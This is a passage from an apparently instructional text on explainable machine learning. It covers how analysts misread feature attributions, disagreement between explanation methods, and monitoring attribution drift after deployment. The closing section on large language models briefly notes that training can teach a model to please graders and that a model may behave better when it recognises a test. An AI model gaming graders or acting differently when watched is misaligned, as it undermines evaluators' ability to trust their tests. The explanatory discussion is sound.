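When participants in Adebayo's study did not know which cue to look for, no kind of explanation led them to reject a faulty model. This was partly because the explanations were weak, but even an accurate explanation does not help if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Analysts could misunderstand the lender's explanation, which gives missed payments a term of −0.2, in three ways. One analyst might read the −0.2 as a fall of 20 percentage points in the chance of default, when it is a change in log odds. This is a *misreading* of the display, and the only one of the three errors that clearer chart labels would have helped to prevent. Another analyst might see income and debt at the top of the chart, as expected, and look no further. Accepting an explanation because it matches expectations is a form of *confirmation bias*. A third might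 notice that missed payments seem to lower the risk, and decide that these borrowers must have learned to be careful. This is *rationalisation*, or inventing a story for a surprising result instead of investigating it. The lender found the real reason, the guarantors, only by reading the files.

People can misread even a simple display. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) studied how people read text in which highlighting showed each word's importance to a model. Irrelevant properties, such as a word's length, affected how important people thought the word was.

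### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed all three errors among professionals. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task for eleven others. The task used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants saw charts of the terms in an additive model like the one for pneumonia. The other five saw SHAP charts for a model made of many decision trees. Both models were about 90% accurate, and everyone received a printed tutorial.

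| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced age with 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal employees among three names for the same thing | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
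| Change over time | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The first four problems were faults in the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 opportunities, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. On average, they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody worked with a fault-free version of the data, so the experiment does not show how often they would have raised false alarms.

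The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38. One participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result for age matched SHAP's, and concluded, "All's good!" The test was a reasonable check of the chart against the data, but it could not reveal a fault in the data. Several participants trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

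The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. They asked what the score axis meant in charts that explained one prediction, the effect of one feature, or the model as a whole:

| Description of the score axis | One prediction | One feature | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
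| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People who misunderstood the scores often thought they were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Participants who used the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used SHAP.

For 97 of the 197 people, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across the survey, about two thirds of the ratings favoured deployment. One person with rearranged SHAP charts explained that education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and being white indicated a high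 income, "which makes actual sense".

Nonsensical charts did not put off the participants who gave high ratings, but the charts may not have persuaded them, because some participants based their rating on the model's accuracy and their own experience. People who had used machine learning for longer tended to give lower ratings, as did those who read the charts more accurately.

A later experiment included a group without ready-made explanations. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about similar census data and a model. The group without an explanation tool answered 59% correctly, compared with 41% to 44% for the four groups with tools. People with tools often chose a wrong answer that matched whatever stood out most in a chart. They averaged three to five minutes on the questions, while the group without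 tools averaged about twenty. Interactive dashboards took more effort than static charts and did not improve accuracy.

The group without a tool could still produce explanations, and hints supplied some of the code, but it took effort. Its members were much more likely to read documentation and write their own code. The result is therefore stronger evidence against charts that let people finish in four minutes than against explanations in general.

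### Decisions about single cases

A much larger body of research tests whether explanations help people who receive advice from an AI system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues describe this meta-analysis as covering 370 studies, about half of which provided explanations. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether people received an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

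Experiments from 2026 are broadly consistent with this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong. The results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* are more favourable. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people rightly followed or overruled the AI, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

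These findings apply only indirectly to developers who are checking a model. Participants had to judge individual cases, such as whether a hotel review was fake, while a developer has to judge the rule behind all the predictions. An explanation that doesn't help with the first task can still help with the second, as with the importer's two networks. Many participants were also students or online workers, and developers can investigate a model in ways the participants could not. The meta-analysis compared experiments that differed in many respects, so an average effect near zero could hide benefits in some tasks and harm in others.

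Research on how people notice a model's mistakes is closer to the developer's problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, some of whom could see how the model worked. Seeing this did not make them better at following the model when they should have. According to Kaur and colleagues, the experiments also showed that too much detail can overload people and lead them to follow the model's mistakes.

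### When methods disagree

Developers often compute several explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Nearly all thought it meaningless to compare raw scores from different methods. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

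Krishna's team turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is *feature agreement*, the share of the top k features that two explanations, A and B, have in common:

feature agreement = |topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k

Suppose A ranks an applicant's features as income (lowers risk), missed payments (raises it) and debt (raises it), and B ranks them as income (raises it), debt (raises it) and missed payments (raises it). With k = 3, feature agreement is 1. *Rank agreement* also requires the same position, so it is 1/3, because only income matches. *Sign agreement* requires the same direction but not the same position, so it is 2/3. *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and direction, so it is 0. The other two measures compare the order of features the user selects, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that A and B put in the same order.

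The researchers compared six methods on tables, text and photographs. For a neural network that classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same large regions, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

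Feature agreement can make methods look more consistent than they are. With k = 5 and only seven features, two random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. On the tables, gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but methods from different pairs mostly disagreed. In a linear model, a feature with weight w and value x has a gradient of w, which is how much the output changes per unit change in the feature. Its integrated-gradients score from a baseline of zero is wx, which is how much the feature contributes to the output. A feature with a large weight and a small value therefore ranks high by gradient and low by integrated gradients.

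Few practitioners seem to choose between methods on these grounds. In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. Their main reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suited data in tables (23%). Fourteen participants had seen explanations disagree in their own work. Of these, seven used a personal rule of thumb to resolve disagreements, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

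### Why agreement with intuition is a poor test

Researchers use this test too. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) observes that researchers often defend a method by pointing out that its results make sense, and cites the papers on LIME and the pneumonia model as examples. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that its own research team noticed they were doing the same. When they previewed heat maps over text, they thought a map was good if it marked the words they would have marked themselves.

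This test favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are accurate. A fruit inspector who applies it will discard a heat map that correctly marks the glare. Trying more methods makes the problem worse. If each of three methods has an independent 20% chance of wrongly marking the fruit instead of the glare, there is a 49% chance that at least one will produce a reassuring map.

A reassuring explanation can also make the prediction more believable. In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw explanations of image classifications tended to believe the model was right even when it was wrong.

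Intuition can also lead experts to miss discoveries, because they may blame the method when they see something odd. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to study a model of who survived the *Titanic*. Some charts showed signs that the model had fitted unusual data points too closely. Several experts took this as a reason to distrust SHAP, and only two recognised that the problem was in the data or the model. Novices instead treated SHAP as the truth and made up stories to fit it, such as first-class passengers having more lifeboats nearby.

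Some surprises in an explanation come from how the data were recorded, rather than from errors in the method or faults in the model. A physician could have dismissed the flat stretch in the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve as an artefact, but it led the researchers to discover how staff recorded normal heart rates.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest remedy is to write predictions down before looking, as the lender did. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers should use intuition to form hypotheses that a test could refute. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) propose a structured way to test such hypotheses against attributions in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*. If an analyst had written that predicted income would rise smoothly through the thirties, the spike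 at 38 would have counted as a failed prediction and been harder to explain away. The case for this remedy rests more on argument than on experiments with reviewers. Writing predictions down also does little to catch faults that nobody thinks to make a prediction about, such as three names for federal employees.

Better evidence supports mixing in sham explanations, though much of it comes from ordinary statistical charts. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) describes a *lineup*, in which an analyst hides the real chart among others, usually 19, made from simulated data without the suspected pattern. A viewer who cannot see a difference has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. If five people look independently, the chance that two or more pick it by luck is about 2.3%. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) reports experiments in which viewers detected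 an effect about as well as a standard statistical test, and much better when the data violated the test's assumptions.

Sham explanations can come from networks with random weights or, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests, from networks trained on shuffled labels. These test whether reviewers can see anything the model has learned. To test whether reviewers can recognise reliance on glare, the importer would need shams from networks trained without the flash, which take more work to make. Controls of this general kind can change a study's conclusions, as in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021), where adding them changed which models appeared to perform best.

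Sham explanations also test how well reviewers can recognize real ones. Suppose a reviewer approves 16 of 20 real explanations and 14 of 20 shams. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, so the reviewer's approval is very weak evidence that an explanation is real.

Independent reviewers can catch what one person misses. Four of the eleven data scientists in the 2020 study noticed the spike at 38. A random pair from the eleven would have a 62% chance of including at least one of those four, and a random group of four would have an 89% chance. Only one person noticed the duplicate categories, so a group of four would have a 36% chance of including that person. More reviewers would presumably also raise more false alarms. Reviewers should record their findings before they talk, so that they don't all adopt one person's interpretation. Naqvi and colleagues suggest mixing experts with novices,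 because the novices inspected the charts more thoroughly and the experts questioned them more, but they did not test such teams. A model's owner can make its explanations misleading, so outside reviewers need access to the model itself.

Using several explanation methods helps mainly when they disagree, because that shows something needs investigating. Agreement is weaker evidence, since methods can share a flaw. It may also partly reflect how the model was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), for example, makes agreement between explanation methods one of the training goals. A team should choose methods that suit its question before it sees the results.

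One of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had seen two explanations of the same prediction from the same model. In the first, a bankruptcy was a reason to refuse a loan, and in the second it was a reason to grant it. The interviewee thought the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. Removing the bankruptcy from the application and running the model again would have shown which way it affected the decision.

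## Monitoring explanations after deployment

A model that passes every check before release can still fail later if conditions change. Suppose a recession begins after the lender starts using its model on live applications. More applicants might have missed payments, which would be *input drift*, a change in the inputs the model receives. Or the applications might look the same as before, but applicants with missed payments might default twice as often. This would be *concept drift*, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

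The lender can also compute attributions for each month's predictions and compare them with attributions from before the release. A change in the attributions is called *explanation drift*. The advantage of this comparison is that the lender can make it on the day of the predictions, months before learning who defaults. However, the attributions contain no information about those defaults.

### Why attributions can miss a change in outcomes

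An attribution depends on the model, the input and the reference cases that fill in absent features. It does not depend on what happened to the applicant afterwards. Let S(f, x) be the attributions for input x under model f, with fixed reference cases. Take any set A of possible attributions, and let B be the set of inputs whose attributions are in A. If neither the model nor the distribution of inputs has changed, then

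P( S(f, X_new) in A ) = P( X_new in B ) = P( X_old in B ) = P( S(f, X_old) in A )

The distribution of attributions is therefore the same as before, whatever has happened to the outcomes.

For example, suppose the lender's model adds 0.4 to the log odds of default for applicants with two or more missed payments, and 5% of applicants are in this group. In an additive model, the Shapley value of this feature is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for the group and 0.4 × (−0.05) = −0.02 for everyone else. If the group's true default rate doubles from 7% to 14% and the mix of applicants stays the same, the lender will still compute the same two values every month.

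*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example and acknowledges that its monitor, which compares attributions, cannot detect concept drift. The proof also covers predictions, the model's confidence and anything else that a monitor computes from the model and its inputs alone. Concept drift often occurs together with input drift, as it may have done in the pandemic, and attributions may then respond to the input drift, but the lender can't count on that.

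### Attributing the model's errors

Once outcomes are known, the lender can explain the model's errors instead of its predictions. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, use Shapley values to divide the error on each case among the features. If the model predicts f(x) and the true outcome is y, the squared error is

(f(x) − y)² = average error with all features filled in from reference cases + Σ φᵢ

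A negative φᵢ means that using feature i made the prediction more accurate, and a positive one means that it made the prediction worse.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts how long operations will last. Most take 100 minutes, but those in room 6 take 140. The model has learned this, so it correctly predicts 140 minutes for an operation in room 6. Without the room number it would have predicted about 100, with a squared error of 1,600, so the room's score is about −1,600. Then a software update swaps the codes for rooms 6 and 13. A 100-minute operation in room 13 now appears in the data as one in room 6, so the model predicts 140 minutes and the room's score is about +1,600.

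The swap may barely change the overall error. If the two rooms handle 2% of operations and the average squared error is normally 2,500, the swap raises it by 32, or about 1.3%. Counting operations per room wouldn't reveal the swap either if the hospital used both rooms equally often.

Lundberg and colleagues tested explanation-based monitoring on records of 147,000 procedures from two large hospitals. They trained a model with 2,185 features on the first year of data, then ran it on the next three years as if it were in use. Two thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the codes for rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the plot of the room 6 feature's effect on the error moved clearly from negative to positive.

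The plots also revealed problems that nobody had planted and that data cleaning had missed. Soon after the simulated release, the feature for general anaesthesia suddenly began to add to the error. Lundberg and colleagues checked the hospital records and found that the field for the type of anaesthesia was blank for some procedures at one hospital. Software normally filled in this field when staff completed a note about the anaesthetic, but a temporary configuration fault had broken the link.

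The other problem came from a change in medical practice. One feature marked patients who were having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring tissue around the veins that enter the heart. The feature lowered the model's error at first, but it became steadily less useful and eventually raised the error. The hospital had begun using a catheter that freezes the tissue, which is quicker than burning it point by point. Better burning catheters and specialised technologists had also shortened the procedure. This was concept drift, because the same entry in the record now went with a shorter operation. The drift would not have changed the attributions of the model's predictions.

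Chance is a poor explanation for these findings, even though anyone who looks through thousands of plots will find some odd ones by chance. The p-value for the change in the ablation feature was 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is still tiny when multiplied by 2,185 to allow for every feature. In both cases the researchers also found a cause outside the model. They did not report how many plots looked suspicious for no reason, so the false alarm rate is unknown. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) develops a more formal method, which tests statistically for a change in the model's expected error and links it to particular features.

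### Comparing attributions from two periods

The detector that Mougan and colleagues propose is for organisations that do not yet have outcomes. It works in five steps:

1. Compute attributions for validation data that resemble the training data but played no part in training.
2. Compute attributions for the new data, using the same model.
3. Mix the two sets and train a second model, the detector, to tell from the attributions alone which set a case came from.
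4. Measure the detector's AUC on cases held back from its own training. An AUC of 0.5 means that it is guessing, and a higher value means that the attributions have changed.
5. Explain the detector, to find out which features' attributions changed most.

Monitoring explanations can be better than monitoring inputs because it does not flag input changes that do not affect the model. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature that had no link to the outcome. A test on the inputs flagged the change, but the attributions and predictions stayed the same.

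Monitoring explanations can also detect changes that testing each input separately misses. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on an outcome that was the product of two independent features plus a little noise, then gave the features a correlation of 0.2. Tests on each feature alone found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for both. The attributions changed because each one depends on both features. If a model computes x₁x₂ exactly and both features average zero in the reference cases, each feature's Shapley value is half the product. The average product is 0 without correlation and 0.2 with it, so the average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1.

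Monitoring predictions can miss a different kind of change, where shifts in the features cancel out. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ might be trained on data with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. If the two features swap ranges, the distribution of predictions stays the same, but the attributions change. However, two different predictions must have different attributions, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains, because Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

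| What changed | Each input separately | Predictions | Attributions of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature that the model ignores | Change | No change | No change |
| The correlation between two features that the model multiplies | No change | Change | Change |
| Two features, with effects that cancel out | Change | No change | Change |
| Only the relation between inputs and outcomes | No change | No change | No change |

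The model and its inputs determine the attributions, so in principle a perfect test of all the inputs together would detect every change that affects the attributions. But attributions give more weight to what the model uses, which makes some changes easier to find with limited data. When Mougan and colleagues raised the correlation between two features step by step, the AUC of their attribution-based detector had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the change. For the same kind of detector trained on the raw inputs, the correlation was 0.18. A simple distance between the old and new predictions did almost as well as the attributions, at 0.97.

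The advantage could disappear on real data. In an experiment with US income data, the new data contained a growing share of people from a racial group missing from the training data, and race was not among the features. The detector's result correlated with the new group's share at 0.98. An ordinary statistical test on the inputs reached 0.99, and the difference was not significant.

The attributions were more useful for finding out what had changed. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californians' incomes in 2014 and ran it on 2018 data from California and elsewhere. The attributions differed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, mainly in those for place of birth. For a model that predicted long commutes, Kansas differed most, so how unusual a population is can depend on the model.

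No single AUC is a sensible alarm threshold for every model. For one income model, the AUC was 0.62 when the detector was a logistic regression and 0.52 when it was a decision tree. Sample size matters too. With 5,000 held-back cases from each period, even an AUC of 0.512 would be statistically significant, although a change that small might not affect any decision. Mougan and colleagues also warn that the detector cannot predict how much a model's accuracy will fall, and they tested it only on tabular data.

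### Amazon's ranking score

A simpler way to monitor attributions is to check whether the most important features are still in the same order. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, built such a check into SageMaker, its platform for machine learning. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, the check uses a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

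NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in the training data, f′ᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in the live data, and a is a feature's attribution in the training data. The divisor log₂(i + 1) rises from 1 for first place to 2 for third, so the top places count most. A score of 1 means the order has not changed, and SageMaker raises an alert if the score falls below 0.90.

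Suppose the lender's baseline attributions are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for missed payments:

| Order in the live data | Weighted sum | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments | 0.5 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.789 | 1 | No |
| Missed payments, income, debt | 0.2 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.3/2 = 0.665 | 0.665/0.789 = 0.84 | Yes |
| Debt, income, missed payments | 0.3 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.715 | 0.715/0.789 = 0.91 | No |

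The lender would get an alert if missed payments moved from third place to first, but not if income lost first place to debt. The live attributions affect the score only through their order. If they became 0.90 for income, 0.06 for debt and 0.04 for missed payments, the model would be relying almost entirely on income, but the score would still be 1.

The threshold can even be impossible to cross. If the baseline attributions were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the lowest possible score would be 0.993, so no reordering could trigger an alert. A team that uses this check should first calculate the scores for the changes it wants to catch.

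Mougan and colleagues compared the ranking score with their detector. In a simulation that raised both features by the same amount, the distribution of attributions changed but the order of the features did not, so the ranking score did not detect the change. In the income experiment, the ranking score's correlation with the new group's share was 0.81 for a model made of many trees and 0.37 for a logistic regression. The detector's correlation was 0.98 for both models.

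An alert also does little to help find the cause. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* explains that SageMaker scores all the features together, so the alert does not name a specific feature. Someone has to open the full report and compare the attributions.

AWS closed this monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs users to open-source replacements and lists attribution drift as something they can monitor. But none of the seven ready-made solutions it lists has a stated focus on attribution drift. For predictive models, they focus on input drift and on accuracy once outcomes are known.

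### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tested attribution monitoring on a sudden and severe change, the COVID-19 pandemic. Their model predicted whether a patient arriving at the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England would be admitted. They trained it on 40,309 pre-pandemic visits and tested it on 37,367 later pre-pandemic visits and 4,726 visits during the pandemic. The study analysed real records retrospectively, so staff received no alerts at the time.

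The model's AUC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. However, the weekly AUC did not fall significantly in the first weeks of March 2020, although patients and staff were already behaving differently. Average precision, a common summary of how often predicted admissions are correct, was misleading. It rose because a larger share of the patients who still came needed admission, even though the model raised more false alarms at a fixed rate of detecting admissions.

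Duckworth and colleagues averaged the size of each feature's Shapley values week by week. They first scaled each patient's values to add up to one, because a higher admission rate would otherwise have made all the features look more important. Respiration rate, mode of arrival and the "triage discriminator", a detailed code for the patient's symptoms, became more important, while the main complaint and the number of existing illnesses became less important.

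The researchers then searched the records for explanations. Fewer patients were walking in, and those who came by ambulance tended to be sicker. Staff were also measuring vital signs more often. At first the record system had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and recorded specific signs, such as low blood oxygen, in the triage discriminator. When the hospital later added a COVID-19 category, a model trained before the pandemic would have treated it as missing information.

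The attributions therefore pointed to features worth investigating. It is less clear whether they would have made a good alarm, because Duckworth and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold or count false alarms. Respiration rate had also become more important from December 2019, which they think may reflect the flu season. They present this as a possible early warning of disease, but a team that only wanted to know whether its model still worked might have considered it a false alarm.

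Duckworth and colleagues also suggest that if accuracy falls while attributions stay stable, the cause is concept drift. This is a reasonable first guess, but weekly averages can stay level while attributions for individual patients change, and errors in recording outcomes would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that they cannot formally detect concept drift. Five years later, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) still finds little research on how changes over time affect models that predict admissions at triage.

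### When the top features stay the same

A newer comparison is less favourable to attributions. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, altered the test data with random noise or rescaling, and checked whether this changed which features had the largest average SHAP values. The top features often stayed the same, even when a separate drift detector raised an alarm.

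The most worrying result came from records of criminal defendants. After a strong disturbance to age and race, the share of people whom the model labelled high-risk when their correct label was low-risk rose from 37.84% to 70.39% in the protected group and from 10.17% to 36.17% in the other group. Age was not among the five most important features by SHAP before or after the disturbance, so someone watching that list would have had no reason to suspect age.

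Zafar and colleagues also trained models on real household spending data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on data from the pandemic year 2020. The random forest's AUC fell from 85.9% to 84.5%, and its five most important features stayed in the same order. The boosted trees' AUC fell from 85.6% to 82.9%, and only two of their top five features kept their positions. Whether an organisation receives an alert about an event can therefore depend on which model it uses.

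These results are compatible with those of Mougan and colleagues, who compared whole distributions of attributions instead of lists of top features. A short list of averages discards most of the information in those distributions, so the top two features can keep their ranks even when their effects on a particular group of people change completely.

Sometimes the list of top features was arguably right to stay the same, because the model's performance had barely changed. When Zafar and colleagues added mild noise to the spending data, the random forest's AUC went from 87.00% to 86.99% and its top five features did not change. Their system, which combines several monitors, still raised an alert.

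The monitoring system described by Zafar and colleagues raised an alert in all 22 of the comparisons they report. All 22 involved drift, so a system that always raised an alert would have done equally well. One of its monitors fits a new decision tree to imitate the model and checks whether the tree's top features have changed, but fitting a tree to a different sample can be enough to change it. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false alarms and recommend tests on data without drift.

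### False alarms and late outcomes

If the lender tests 40 features every week and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it can expect about 21 false alarms a year. After investigating ten of them, staff may ignore the next alert even if it is real.

By default, one of AWS's sample systems raises an alert when more than 30% of features have drifted, and another does so when more than 5% have. The lender can choose a better threshold than these defaults by running its monitor on past months in which it knows of no fault and finding a threshold that would have produced an acceptable number of alerts. For seasonal businesses, the same month of the previous year is a fairer comparison than the previous month. The lender should also plant faults in a copy of its data, as Lundberg and colleagues did with the room codes, to measure how often the monitor misses them.

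A model's errors are better evidence than its attributions of whether it still works, but they can arrive late. A hospital that predicts how long operations will take can check each prediction as soon as the operation ends, but a lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. The first outcomes the lender sees are also not typical. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 loans it makes in January will default within a year, and that 10 have done so by the end of March. If it then measures errors only on loans whose outcome is known, it will have ten defaults and no repayments, and the model will seem to have underestimated the risk of all ten borrowers.

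A fairer check uses all 1,000 loans and an outcome known early, such as whether the borrower missed a payment in the first three months. The lender compares the results with those of earlier loans at the same age. This check relies on another process assumption, that the early outcome still predicts later default. The lender can test that assumption on older loans.

To attribute errors later, the lender also has to save records when the model makes each prediction. AWS's samples attach an ID to each prediction and use it to match the outcome when it arrives. The lender should store the exact inputs and the model version with that ID, because someone may correct the applicant's record or retrain the model before the outcome is known.

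Some tools, including one used by Zafar and colleagues, estimate a model's current accuracy from its confidence, without waiting for outcomes. If a model gives each of 100 applicants a 10% risk of default, such a tool estimates that ten will default. This works only while about 10% of applicants given that risk do default, so it fails under concept drift for the same reason attributions do.

### Retraining

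When an organisation retrains its model, the attributions can change because the inputs changed or because the model did. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) separates the two causes in an audit covering 21 months. The researchers train one model on the first three months and explain its predictions for each later month, so any change must come from the data. In a second version, they retrain the model every month before explaining it, which adds the effect of the new models. They compare the two versions for all transactions, for actual frauds and for the 1% of transactions with the highest scores, because a change among the few frauds could disappear in an average over all transactions.

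The lender can separate the effect of a change in applicants from the effect of retraining with three calculations. Suppose missed payments account for 30% of the total attribution when the old model runs on last year's applications, 32% when it runs on this year's, and 45% when the new model runs on this year's. Then 2 percentage points of the increase come from the applicants and 13 from retraining.

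The 13 points could mean that missed payments now predict default more strongly. A retrained model learns from recent outcomes, so its attributions can reflect concept drift that the old model's attributions could not. Mougan and colleagues show this with two simulated datasets that have the same inputs but use different formulas for the outcomes. Models trained on the two datasets had clearly different attributions, although the distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions looked the same.

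But the 13 points could also be due to chance in training, since changing only the random seed can change a model's attributions. The lender should therefore train several copies on last year's data and several on this year's, and check whether attributions differ more between years than between copies trained on the same year's data.

### Predictions that alter outcomes

A deployed model can change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of getting worse, and nurses respond by watching them closely. If 10 get worse instead of 40, the model will appear to have overestimated the risk. The features behind its warnings will seem to add to its errors, although the warnings were correct and useful. If the hospital then retrains the model on these outcomes, the model will learn that such patients are at low risk, the same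 mistake as in the pneumonia data.

A model's prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts, as when doctors admit patients because the model predicted admission. Measured errors then fall, and the features behind the prediction look more reliable than they are.

More monitoring of the same data will not correct either problem. The hospital has to record who saw each prediction and what they did in response. It can then examine cases in which staff never saw the prediction, for example because the model ran silently for the first month. It can also withhold the prediction from a small random group, where doing so is safe and ethical. A lender's measured errors cover only the people it approved.

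### What an alert should trigger

An alert should start an investigation, not automatic retraining, because the right response depends on the cause. Lundberg's two unplanned discoveries call for opposite responses. Ablations had really become shorter, so retraining on recent operations would have helped. The blank anaesthesia field, however, was a fault in the records. A model retrained on those records might have learned that a blank field meant general anaesthesia, and would then have made new mistakes when the hospital repaired the link.

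A sensible investigation starts with the cheapest checks:

1. Look for faults in the data, such as blank fields, new categories, swapped codes or changed units.
2. Find the features and the groups of people with the largest changes, and check whether the same change happens every year.
3. Ask the people who do the work what has changed. The monitoring plot could not have told anyone about new catheters.
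4. Test the suspected cause by changing it. If someone may have swapped two codes, swap them back in a copy of the data and count how many decisions change.
5. Obtain outcomes for a sample of recent cases, and compare error rates between groups as well as overall.

Attributions can help with the second step even if the alert came from another method. *DriftGuard* (2026), a supply chain forecasting system, uses changes in SHAP values to look for the cause of drift and to guide the repair.

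*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists possible responses to a confirmed fault, including repairing the data, changing the system's settings, returning to an earlier version of the model, retraining it and restricting what the system may do. If a wrong decision could cause serious harm, the restriction should come first, during the investigation. The lender could send all applications with missed payments to a loan officer until it knows why the alert occurred.

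Little evidence exists on how well monitoring works in real use. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live production. The tools largely automated the detection of problems, but people still did much of the investigating and responding.

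## Explanations as evaluation evidence for large language models

The lender's default model takes the same columns for every applicant and returns one number, so the lender can ask how each column affects that number. A large language model has no fixed list of features. It takes any text and writes more text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The lender could use the same model to make a recommendation from a thirty-page loan file, draft a letter, or repair a spreadsheet.

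An attribution for this model might score 20,000 tokens of the file for their effect on a single word of the recommendation, and the next word would need a new set of scores. There is also often no recorded outcome to compare the answer with, because two very different letters can both be good.

Language models also change the assumptions that need checking. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using methods such as *reinforcement learning*, which rewards answers that people or automatic graders score highly. They assume that this has taught the model to do the task well, but it may instead have taught the model to do whatever the graders like. They also assume that the model behaves in use as it did in tests. Unlike a pneumonia model, a language model can recognise signs that it is being tested and may behave better because of them. Evaluators still make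 process assumptions too, for example that the test environment is what they think it is.

### What the model writes about its own reasoning

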